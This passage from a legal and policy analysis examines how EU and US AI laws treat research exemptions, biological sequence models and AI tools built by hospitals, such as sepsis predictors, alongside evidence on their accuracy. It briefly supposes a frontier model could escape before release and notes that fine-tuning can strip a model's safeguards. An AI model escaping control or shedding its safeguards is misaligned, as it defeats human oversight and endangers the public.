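
Liane Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, warned in *The AI Act's Research Exemption: A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?* (2023) that the draft AI Act's research exemption could allow regulatory arbitrage, which means organising an activity so that weaker rules apply to it. She argued that the draft ignored how often modern research brings public and private organisations together, and that both kinds of organisation could use the exemption to avoid duties.

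A company that wants a tool to rank job applicants could fund a university project on "fairness in hiring", send its engineers to work on it and describe everything they build as research. During the project, no one would have to manage the tool's risks or document its design under the Act, and the company would then take the finished tool.

Under the final text, the company could only delay its duties. It has the full duties once it markets the tool or puts it into service, even if the tool began as pure research. The delay adds little risk of harm to individuals, because the tool can't reject anybody while it stays in the laboratory, and the exclusion doesn't cover tests on real applicants.

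Wernick and Meding argue that the Act's research exclusion is too narrow. A project can fail the "sole purpose" test as soon as it has a commercial aim, and researchers who work with a company often can't foresee when that will happen. Wernick and Meding accept that generous exceptions would make the Act less effective at regulating companies, but they think researchers need specific rules on publication.

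Bizzaro and Napolitano also blame the distinction between commercial and non-commercial research, which they call outdated. They compare the exclusions with the special rules for research in the EU's data protection law, which they think became bureaucratic hurdles, especially for small institutions. They want detailed guidelines and safe harbours, which are conditions a researcher can meet to be sure of complying with the law.

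Both criticisms can be right, because a vague boundary can discourage cautious scientists who have no lawyer and also tempt companies with legal teams to exploit it. Both sides argue from the wording of the law, and neither counts how often these things happen. The narrower final text addresses much of Colonna's concern about products, but the complaint about publication remains unresolved.

Even delaying obligations until a model reaches the market can matter for catastrophic risk, because someone could steal the model, or it could escape, before then. Excluding research before release makes sense for a hiring tool, but the exclusion should end at the danger threshold for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

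### Five difficult cases

In the cases that follow, the model exceeds 10^26 operations unless the text gives another size.

Suppose first that a university publishes its model's weights. If a New York court regarded publication as part of academic research, nobody would have duties under the RAISE Act, because the university would be exempt and the people who downloaded the model wouldn't be its developers. In California, the university would have to publish a transparency report by the time it released the weights. The EU would treat the university as the provider of a model with systemic risk if the release counted as commercial. California's rule is the clearest of the three, and it applies at the right time, because the university can't withdraw the weights after releasing them.

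New York's clause doesn't mention funding, so a university laboratory can keep its exemption even if a company pays for the chips and sees the results first. The company might still count as a frontier developer, because the act covers anyone who "initiated the training" and its definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert". A company whose engineers helped to run the training would be easier to bring under the act than one that only provided money. Under EU law, the project would probably fail the "sole purpose" test if the company wanted a product, but the exclusion for work before release would still apply.

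Under New York's amendment, if researchers leave a university to found a company and take a model with them, the company could sell access to the model with no duties under the act. The university trained the model under its exemption, and the company may never have trained a frontier model itself.

Even the original transfer rule wouldn't have covered every spin-out, because it applied only if the seller kept none of the transferred rights. A university may well license a model while keeping the right to use it for research. New York could solve both problems by treating whoever takes commercial control of a frontier model as its developer. EU law already does something similar, since a company that markets a model under its own name can count as its provider.

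A clinical trial of an AI tool usually involves a much smaller model. Suppose researchers give nurses on two wards a tool that predicts sepsis and compare the patients' outcomes with those on two other wards. The American frontier laws don't apply, because the model took too little compute to train. The EU's general exclusion for research before release isn't enough to exempt the trial, because the trial takes place outside the laboratory.

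This seems right, because a wrong prediction could harm a patient as it would in ordinary care. But an ethics committee and the rules for medical devices also protect these patients, so lawmakers should let researchers use the same evidence for the committee, the device rules and the AI safety obligations. The hospital's duties if it keeps the tool after the trial are a separate question.

The last case is a shared public supercomputer. The Empire AI consortium operates it in a state-owned facility at the University at Buffalo, according to the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024). The state is investing $275 million, as the Central New York Business Journal's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium* reports. The seven founding members include Cornell, Columbia and the Flatiron Institute, a private research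 institute that isn't a university.

Companies will probably use the centre too. From May 2027, its annual reports must list its private-sector partners and the number of small businesses that have had access to the supercomputer, according to the New York State Senate's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2024).

Empire AI's exemption is broader than the universities', because it doesn't depend on academic research. It shouldn't protect a company that trains its own frontier model on Empire AI's computers, since the company would be the developer and the exemption names only the consortium and the centre. If Empire AI only supplies computing power, it doesn't need an exemption, because the act puts no duties on suppliers.

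The exemption therefore matters only if Empire AI trains a frontier model itself. It would then have no duties under the act, even if it built the model for a commercial partner. The legislature could narrow the exemption by adding the condition it already places on universities.

### Biological models

The argument that universities have too little compute to build dangerous models is weakest in biology. Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to study diseases and design medicines. Some could also help people cause harm. Academic groups build some of the leading biological models with far less compute than the general limits.

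Evo 2 (2025) is a DNA model that the non-profit Arc Institute developed with university researchers and the chip maker Nvidia. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula for training compute gives

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a forty-fifth of the American limit and less than a quarter of the EU's. At the chip prices in the table, the run would cost about $3 million. The developers left some viral data out of training as a precaution and published the weights. Both decisions were voluntary under the frontier laws.

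Lowering the compute limit in these laws might not be enough to cover a model that handles only DNA. California and New York regulate only foundation models, which must have a broad training data set, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A developer could argue that a DNA model has none of these, however much compute it used. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model also requires significant generality. Both state laws list help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks, but may not cover a model built specifically for biology.

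President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Evo 2's training compute was well above the lower threshold. But the order required reports only from "companies", so a university might have exceeded the threshold without having to report anything. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

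The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced tools and placed 13 in its category of greatest concern. Eight of those were fully open. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguards.

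The index records experts' judgements about how tools could be misused, not evidence that anyone has misused them. It also covers 57 tools selected for being advanced, so the proportion of worrying ones must be lower among biological tools in general. Still, most of the tools of greatest concern were fully open, which weakens the case for exempting developers on the grounds that they are academic or publish openly.

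A separate limit for biology would also burden harmless research. A run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000, which an ordinary research grant could cover, and many models of that size will be harmless. If a safety test cost $100,000, it would add about 70 percent to the cost of the smallest runs above the limit, but only about 3 percent to the cost of a run like Evo 2's.

Compute is also an even rougher proxy for biological models than for general ones, because what a biological model can do depends heavily on its training data. If lawmakers used the lower limit as the filter in a two-stage law, they could add a short questionnaire about training data, so that testers would examine only the few models whose answers raised concern.

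Universities would need to be included, since exempting them would leave out many of the developers the lower limit is meant to cover. Their funders could pay for the tests, and could also make testing a condition of the grant, which would cover new academic models before any legislature acted.

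## How would a hospital-hosted model be classified?

Hospitals use their models on patients, whereas universities mostly study theirs, so the main danger from a hospital's model is harm to individuals. Its classification depends less on compute than on what the tool is for and who built it, changed it or received a copy, so the same model can bring heavy duties in one hospital and almost none in another.

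A hospital can work out its position by asking five questions:

1. What will staff use the tool for? Software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, comes under the law on medical devices, and the EU AI Act has a separate entry for emergency triage.
2. Who developed the system and put it into service? In the EU, that organisation is the provider and has most of the duties.
3. Does device law require an outside body to assess the tool? If so, the AI Act usually counts it as high-risk.
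4. How much computing did the hospital itself put into the model? A large amount can bring duties for the model as well as for the tool.
5. Will another organisation receive the tool? If so, the hospital loses the lighter EU rules for devices it makes for itself.

The classification depends on whether the hospital rents, runs, fine-tunes, builds or shares the model. The main example is a tool that reads patients' records and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

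### A vendor's tool, used remotely

In the simplest case, the hospital sends records to a vendor's sepsis tool over the internet and hosts nothing. The vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs approval from an independent assessor (a notified body), so the tool is high-risk under the AI Act. Most duties fall on the vendor, but the hospital has to follow the instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, watch for problems and keep the tool's logs for at least six months.

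Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital can become a provider without modifying the model if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, if an emergency department uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank arriving patients by urgency, the hospital takes on the provider's duties, because emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The European Union's 2026 Omnibus then requires the chatbot's vendor to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and sellers of general chatbots have good reason to specify this. The hospital would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

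### American rules for care tools

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
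- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A tool that reads X-rays fails the first condition, no matter how small its model is. A tool that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline and laboratory results behind the suggestion may meet all four. The last condition is the hardest for language models to meet, because the explanation a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

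The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated a single specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a sign that the software was a device. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps developers, but the agency could withdraw its enforcement policy, whereas the four conditions are law.

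The sepsis tool is still hard to classify. The 2022 guidance listed sepsis alarms among the software functions that are devices. A nurse with minutes to act can hardly review the basis for a warning, so an urgent alarm still fits the fourth condition poorly.

If the tool is a device, a vendor that sells it is subject to FDA regulation. The rules for a hospital that makes its own are less clear. Federal law exempts licensed practitioners from registering with the FDA when they make devices solely for use in their own practice. A hospital company might not qualify, because the exemption is written for practitioners, and the exemption removes only some of a manufacturer's duties.

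Another federal rule applies to the hospital regardless of who made the tool. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly all hospitals do. Under a rule the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2024, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify care decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. A language model that reads whole patient records normally takes in age and sex, so the rule probably covers most hospital tools built on one.

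The department said that it may consider a hospital's size and resources, and whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended, when it judges whether the efforts were reasonable. A small clinic therefore isn't exempt but has less to do than a large chain, and a hospital that customises a tool faces closer scrutiny. This is a sensible form of tiering, because patients keep some protection everywhere. However, the rule covers only discrimination, so a tool that missed sepsis equally often in every group of patients could comply.

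### An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines

The hospital might instead download an open-weight model and run it in its own data centre without changing the weights. Its engineers would connect the model to the patient records, write the instructions for spotting sepsis and decide when a nurse gets an alert. The hospital would then have built its own system around someone else's model. Its own use of that system counts as putting it into service, so the hospital would be both provider and deployer.

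For a general-purpose model, the provider is instead whoever develops it and places it on the market, so the company that published the weights keeps the duties for the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a hospital that builds the model into a system in the EU counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. A hospital should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion before downloading the weights.

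A hospital may also get less help with a free model than with a rented one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of truly open-source models may be exempt from giving documentation to those who build on their models, unless the model poses systemic risk. The hospital can test the weights however it likes, but it may have to find the model's weaknesses itself.

The hospital's duties as a provider depend on whether its system is high-risk. A tool that only drafts discharge letters for a doctor to correct probably isn't high-risk, and the duties are light. The sepsis tool is a medical device, so its class depends on a special rule for devices that hospitals make themselves.

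### The in-house device rule

Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets a health institution make and use its own devices without most of the requirements for commercial manufacturers. The device must still meet the regulation's general requirements on safety and performance. The hospital also has to satisfy several conditions:

- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
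- It doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It explains in its records why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs, or can do so well enough.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and gives reasons for any safety requirement that the device doesn't fully meet.
- It documents the design, manufacture and performance in enough detail for the authorities to check, and answers their questions about its use.
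- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

The rule doesn't cover manufacture on an industrial scale. Member states can also inspect hospitals that use it and restrict particular types of device.

These conditions make the in-house rule a form of tiering. A hospital avoids review by a notified body but still has to do much of the same work, and the public declaration lets patients and journalists find out that the device exists. The weakness is that no independent party has to check the tool before staff use it on patients.

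For a sepsis tool, the condition about equivalent devices is probably the hardest to meet. If a vendor sells a certified tool that works well enough on the hospital's patients, the hospital can't rely on Article 5(5) just because its own tool is cheaper. As vendors certify more AI tools, Article 5(5) will cover fewer tools built in-house. This makes sense as long as the certified tools work for local patients, which a hospital can only learn by testing them.

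In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of the device rules that aims to make the in-house conditions more flexible. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a larger change in the same proposal, which would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

### Is an in-house device high-risk?

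Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a third party to assess it. An in-house device needs no such assessment, so it appears to fall outside the high-risk class.

Official guidance supports this reading. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) answered common questions about the two laws in a document also endorsed by the EU's AI Board. Both groups are made up of member-state representatives. A table in the document lists in-house devices as needing no notified body and not meeting the conditions of Article 6(1). It lists the simplest commercial devices, which manufacturers can certify themselves, the same way.

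The guidance isn't binding, as MDCG itself points out, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the law means. A court could take a stricter view, reasoning that a sepsis tool is the type of device that requires third-party assessment and that a hospital avoids the assessment only through an exemption. But the guidance is the more natural reading, because Article 6(1) depends on whether the product has to undergo third-party assessment, and this one doesn't.

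Suppose a hospital can either buy a sepsis tool or build one on the same open-weight model, and both tools miss the same 10 percent of cases. The purchased tool is classified as high-risk and the one the hospital built isn't, although a patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed suffers the same harm either way. A danger threshold would classify both tools by the chance and severity of a mistake rather than by who made them.

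Parts of the AI Act still apply to the in-house tool. MDCG notes that the Act's prohibitions and transparency duties apply whatever a device's class. A hospital that builds a chatbot for patients must therefore make sure patients know they are talking to a machine. Every provider and deployer must also take measures to develop its staff's understanding of AI, but the Omnibus removed the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

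### What the Omnibus did to medical devices

Reports conflict on whether the 2026 Omnibus exempted medical devices from the AI Act, probably because of the Omnibus's drafting history. The Act's first annex lists product laws in two sections. AI in products under Section A, which includes medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B, the requirements apply to manufacturers mainly through the product laws.

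In March 2026, the European Parliament voted for amendments that would have moved the products in Section A to Section B, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* describes, but the amendments were dropped during negotiations. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reported that the political agreement of May 7 exempted industrial AI but not medical devices. MedTech Europe represents device makers and had lobbied for medical devices to be exempted, so it had no reason to report falsely that they weren't.

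The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) states that the position adopted on June 16 replaces the March amendments. The final regulation removes only machinery from Section A, so medical devices stay there. An article from March that reports their removal is out of date.

Two smaller changes could still reduce the compliance work. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicate requirements. The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only makes a scanner more convenient to operate no longer counts unless its failure would endanger someone. The narrower definition doesn't help the sepsis tool, which is itself a device, not a component of one.

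### The triage exception

An in-house device can still be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the AI Act lists the dispatch of emergency services and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses, and this entry applies whether or not a notified body is involved. If a hospital builds its own tool to rank patients in the emergency department, it has all the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

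A sepsis warning on an ordinary ward probably isn't emergency triage, because the hospital has already admitted the patient. But the same software does count as emergency triage if it also decides the order in which patients are seen in the emergency department.

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people don't qualify, and a tool that assesses individual patients' health from their records almost certainly profiles them. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess a triage tool's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The Omnibus lets them refer to the assessment they have already made under data protection law.

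It is less clear how a hospital would prove that an in-house triage device complies. The European Union wants a system that falls under both device law and Annex III to follow the assessment procedure in device law, but device law prescribes none for in-house devices. The sensible solution would be the self-assessment that the AI Act requires for most other Annex III systems, though the hospital should ask its regulator first.

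The high-risk duties for triage tools begin in December 2027 and don't apply to a system already in service by then unless its design later changes significantly. A private hospital that started using a triage tool in November 2027 and didn't significantly change its design could remain exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. This difference has no basis in the danger to patients, but it spares hospitals from rebuilding tools they already rely on.

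### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

In the third case, the hospital fine-tunes the open-weight model on its own records before building the sepsis tool. It is still the provider of the tool, but the fine-tuning may also make it the provider of a general-purpose model.

According to the European Commission, this happens only when the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

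6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A third of this is 2.1 × 10^24. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes all the parameters on 1 billion tokens, roughly a million documents of 1,000 tokens each:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The hospital's fine-tuning is below the limit by a factor of 5,000. At the chip prices assumed earlier, it would cost about $600, while reaching the limit would cost about $2.9 million. Reaching the limit would also take 5 trillion tokens, far more text than a hospital's records contain.

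Developers don't always publish their training compute. If the hospital doesn't know the original model's figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, if it doesn't. The lower limit is still about 80 times the compute the hospital used. An organisation that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the new training data, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the modified version also counts as a systemic-risk model, and the organisation must notify the Commission.

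The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It set the limit relative to the original model because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would have been stricter on users of larger models doing the same work.

Compute is nevertheless a poor measure of how fine-tuning changes a model. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards against misuse, and an hour of careless training on mislabelled records can make a sepsis tool worse. This weakness matters less for harm to patients than for catastrophic misuse, because the hospital is already responsible for the tool as its provider. An organisation that removed the safeguards from a dangerous open-weight model would stay far below the compute limit.

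Fine-tuning a certified tool has different legal consequences from fine-tuning a general model. If fine-tuning substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk sepsis tool, Article 25 can make the hospital the provider of the changed version, and the vendor's certificate no longer covers it. The hospital would then have to get the new version certified or meet the in-house conditions. It would also have to explain why the vendor's original, an obvious candidate for an equivalent device, didn't meet its patients' needs.

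### Could fine-tuning make a hospital chain a frontier developer?

The American frontier laws have no one-third rule. Read literally, they could classify a large hospital chain as a large frontier developer. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts the compute used for "the original training run" together with the compute used for any fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act has the same clause, and the Illinois definition is nearly identical.

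A hospital chain with $2 billion in yearly revenue might fine-tune a model whose original training took 2 × 10^26 operations. The fine-tuning would cost about $600 and add 4.2 × 10^20 operations, about two millionths of the total. The result would be a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the chain counts as having trained that model, its revenue would make it a large frontier developer, and it would have to write and publish a framework for preventing catastrophes.

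The strongest objection to the literal reading is that the same statutes define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the technical limit. The chain used almost none. A supporter of the literal reading could answer that the limit counts the original run, no matter who paid for it. The wording is circular enough to allow both interpretations.

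The rest of the California statute favours the narrower reading. A developer that changes its own frontier model owes a new transparency report only if the new version is "substantially modified". It would be strange if a change too small to require a report from the original developer turned anyone else who made it into a developer. The literal reading would also cover any bank or retailer that had enough revenue and fine-tuned a frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with a law aimed at a few laboratories.

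The legislative history supports the same conclusion. The California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and aimed at developers who use an extraordinary amount of compute. That predecessor, SB 1047, covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an earlier Assembly analysis. This is about 71,000 times what the chain used. Legislators who wanted a much narrower law are unlikely to have dropped that minimum in order to regulate hospitals.

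Published summaries don't settle which reading is correct. The law firm Davis Polk says the threshold in both states counts both the original training and later fine-tuning, which fits the literal reading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the regulated developers as those that trained a high-compute model or initiated its training, which fits the narrow reading. Neither description is about a customer that fine-tunes someone else's model. The literal reading is best treated as untested and probably wrong.

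The question also matters only for base models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example used about a sixteenth of that. The question is more likely to arise when a hospital pays to fine-tune a leading company's closed model through that company's service. The hospital would then have a further defence, because the vendor trains the model on its own computers and keeps the weights. The Commission's guidelines treat control of the weights as a possible sign of who has modified a model, and an American court might find that persuasive.

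If a court adopted the literal reading, the chain would need the framework in any case, but it would need a transparency report only once it "deployed" the model by making it available to a third party. Employed nurses presumably aren't third parties, but independent doctors who treat patients in its hospitals might be. In New York, a public hospital could argue, as a state university could, that the act doesn't cover it. A private teaching hospital couldn't use the act's university exception for ordinary care.

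The FRONTIER Act also counts fine-tuning, so it raises a similar question. But few if any hospital chains would meet its spending test of $1 billion on AI in three years, so a chain would at most have the basic duties.

Legislators could remove the doubt by adding one sentence saying that only the modifier's own compute counts, or by restoring a minimum like the one in Senate Bill 1047. Either change would exempt ordinary fine-tuning in hospitals, but it would also exempt someone who uses little compute to remove a dangerous model's safeguards. Lawmakers who worry about that should prohibit the act itself rather than rely on a compute limit.

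### A model the hospital builds itself

Many clinical tools don't need a language model. A hospital can train a small statistical model on its own records to predict sepsis, using a tiny fraction of the compute specified in any legal threshold. In the EU, the model is an in-house device if it meets the conditions of Article 5(5). It isn't a general-purpose model, because it can do only one thing.

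The Commission's guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, so a hospital could train a very large dictation model without becoming the provider of a general-purpose one.

A hospital that trains its own language model, by contrast, could cross the European Commission's threshold. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens would take about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to cross it, and cost roughly $150,000, which a large teaching hospital could afford. Even if the hospital used the model only on its own wards, the Commission might still treat it as placed on the market, because it does so when a model's internal use is essential to a service for others or affects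 people's rights. Using a model to help decide patients' treatment plausibly meets both conditions.

The hospital would then have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A public hospital could object that treating patients at public expense isn't a commercial activity, and a court may reject the Commission's broad reading of that term. But the duties are modest, and complying would probably cost less than litigation.

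In the United States, a model of this size was trained with a thousandth of the compute that would make it a frontier model, so the hospital has no duties under state frontier laws. FDA and non-discrimination rules apply to the tool as they would to any other tool the hospital makes.

### Sharing the tool with other hospitals

The hospital's position changes most when it shares a tool. In the EU, transferring an in-house device to another legal entity breaks a condition of Article 5(5), even if the transfer is free. The hospital then needs a notified body's approval like any other manufacturer, and the tool becomes a high-risk AI system with the hospital as its provider.

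This makes some sense, because a tool that more hospitals use can harm more patients, and the hospitals that receive it may not understand its limits as well as the one that made it. In the break-even formula, sharing also raises the number of patients over which the hospital can spread the fixed cost of compliance.

But a legal entity is a rough measure of scale. Suppose a hospital group with 20 sites is a single legal entity and treats 400,000 patients a year. It can use its tool at every site, provided the authorities don't regard this as industrial manufacture, yet two independent clinics that treat 5,000 patients each can't share one. A limit on the number of patients, or a requirement to retest the tool at each new site, would match the danger more closely. If the pending reform allows transfers between hospitals, lawmakers could attach such conditions.

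A hospital might try to share only the fine-tuned weights and let each recipient build its own in-house device. If the weights can only predict sepsis, a regulator could reasonably conclude that the hospital has transferred the device. The hospital has a stronger argument that it hasn't if it shares a general medical language model that recipients adapt to their own purposes. But a hospital that distributes a general-purpose model it trained itself is more clearly placing that model on the market, especially if it does so commercially.

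Sharing the tool also changes the hospital's position under American law. The hospital can no longer claim that it makes the tool solely for its own practice, so the FDA would probably treat it as an ordinary manufacturer unless the software meets the four conditions for decision support. Each recipient has its own non-discrimination duty. The frontier laws still don't apply below 10^26 operations, although, read literally, they would count sharing a fine-tuned frontier model as deploying it and require a transparency report.

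The table assumes that the hospital uses the sepsis tool for care on ordinary wards, that the in-house devices meet all the conditions of Article 5(5), and that MDCG's reading is correct. If the tool also triages emergency patients, it is high-risk in every row.

| Case | EU: the tool | EU: the underlying model | US device law | California and New York frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's tool, used remotely | High-risk; the hospital is the deployer | Not the hospital's duty | The vendor deals with the FDA | Nothing for the hospital |
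| Unmodified open-weight model | In-house device, not high-risk; the hospital is provider and deployer | The developer's duty, unless it has excluded the EU | The hospital's duty, unless the tool meets the four conditions; scope of the practitioner exemption unclear | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | As above | The developer's duty, if fine-tuning took no more than a third of the original compute | As above | Nothing if the total is at most 10^26; untested above that |
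| Hospital's own model | As above | The hospital's duty if it is a general-purpose model; otherwise none | As above | Nothing at or below 10^26 |
| Tool shared with other hospitals | High-risk; the hospital is the provider and needs a notified body | As in the row that describes how the hospital made it | The hospital is an ordinary manufacturer, unless the tool meets the four conditions | Nothing at or below 10^26; a transparency report if the hospital is a frontier developer |

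## How safe is the AI that hospitals run themselves?

In the EU, a hospital that meets the conditions for in-house devices can use its own sepsis tool on patients before any outsider has checked it. Whether that is prudent depends on how well such tools work and how carefully hospitals test them.

When hospitals run AI themselves, the danger is almost entirely to patients. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model hardly changes the risk of catastrophe, because anyone who wants the model's help with a weapon can download the same file. Fine-tuning the model on discharge letters doesn't teach it how to make pathogens. A hospital would add to the risk mainly if it held dangerous weights that weren't public, since someone could steal them.

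### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

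A standard measure of such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic's model got 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported. One of the researchers explained that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

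Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. Each health system had first fine-tuned the model on its own records, so the results don't show how well it works without fine-tuning.

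The score at which the model should trigger an alert also differed between sites. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could use 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's threshold. Even with the right threshold for each site, between 74 and 87 percent of flagged patients didn't develop sepsis.

The model also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis cases met the criteria before the model could give a reliable score. A setting that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42 percent of all cases.

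Epic's model is a commercial product, so these results are also a reason not to assume that purchased tools are safe and only home-made ones need testing. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version. The study didn't measure the model's effect on deaths, but if a fault caused one extra death a year at each hospital, 731 more people would die annually. No frontier AI law would treat this as a catastrophic risk, because the deaths would occur one at a time.

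### How many hospitals test their tools?

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' responses to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65 percent used predictive models. Of those that did, 61 percent had checked their models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44 percent had checked for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run these checks if they built their own tools, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger group (also reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

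The association repeated the survey in 2024. By then, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Among hospitals using them, the share that checked all or most of their models rose from 63 to 71 percent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 percent for bias. The table gives the 2024 figures by type of hospital. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive models, and appear to count those that check all or most of their models.

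| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Checks accuracy | Checks for bias | Monitors models in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

A hospital's size matters less than whether it belongs to a group. Large hospitals are 9 percentage points more likely than small ones to check their AI's accuracy, and hospitals in a group are 35 points more likely to do so than independent ones. This may be because groups are richer, but a 60-bed hospital in a national chain can also use the chain's statisticians, while an independent hospital three times its size may have none. An exemption based on the number of beds would favor the chain's hospital, even though the independent one may need more help.

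Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024. The survey recorded whether hospitals had tested their models, but not how well they had done so. It also concerned models that predict or classify, and language models are harder to test because they can be wrong in many more ways.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Few hospitals could run a capable language model on their own machines until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap open-weight model. By early March, at least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models for diagnosis and decision support, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). Chinese medical researchers have warned that the models' "plausible but factually incorrect outputs" could endanger patients, the article reports.

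For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. They found 58 DeepSeek installations in 48 hospitals, 37 of them announced within a month of the first. At least 37 of the 58 ran on the hospital's own systems. Hospitals intended 35 of them to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment.

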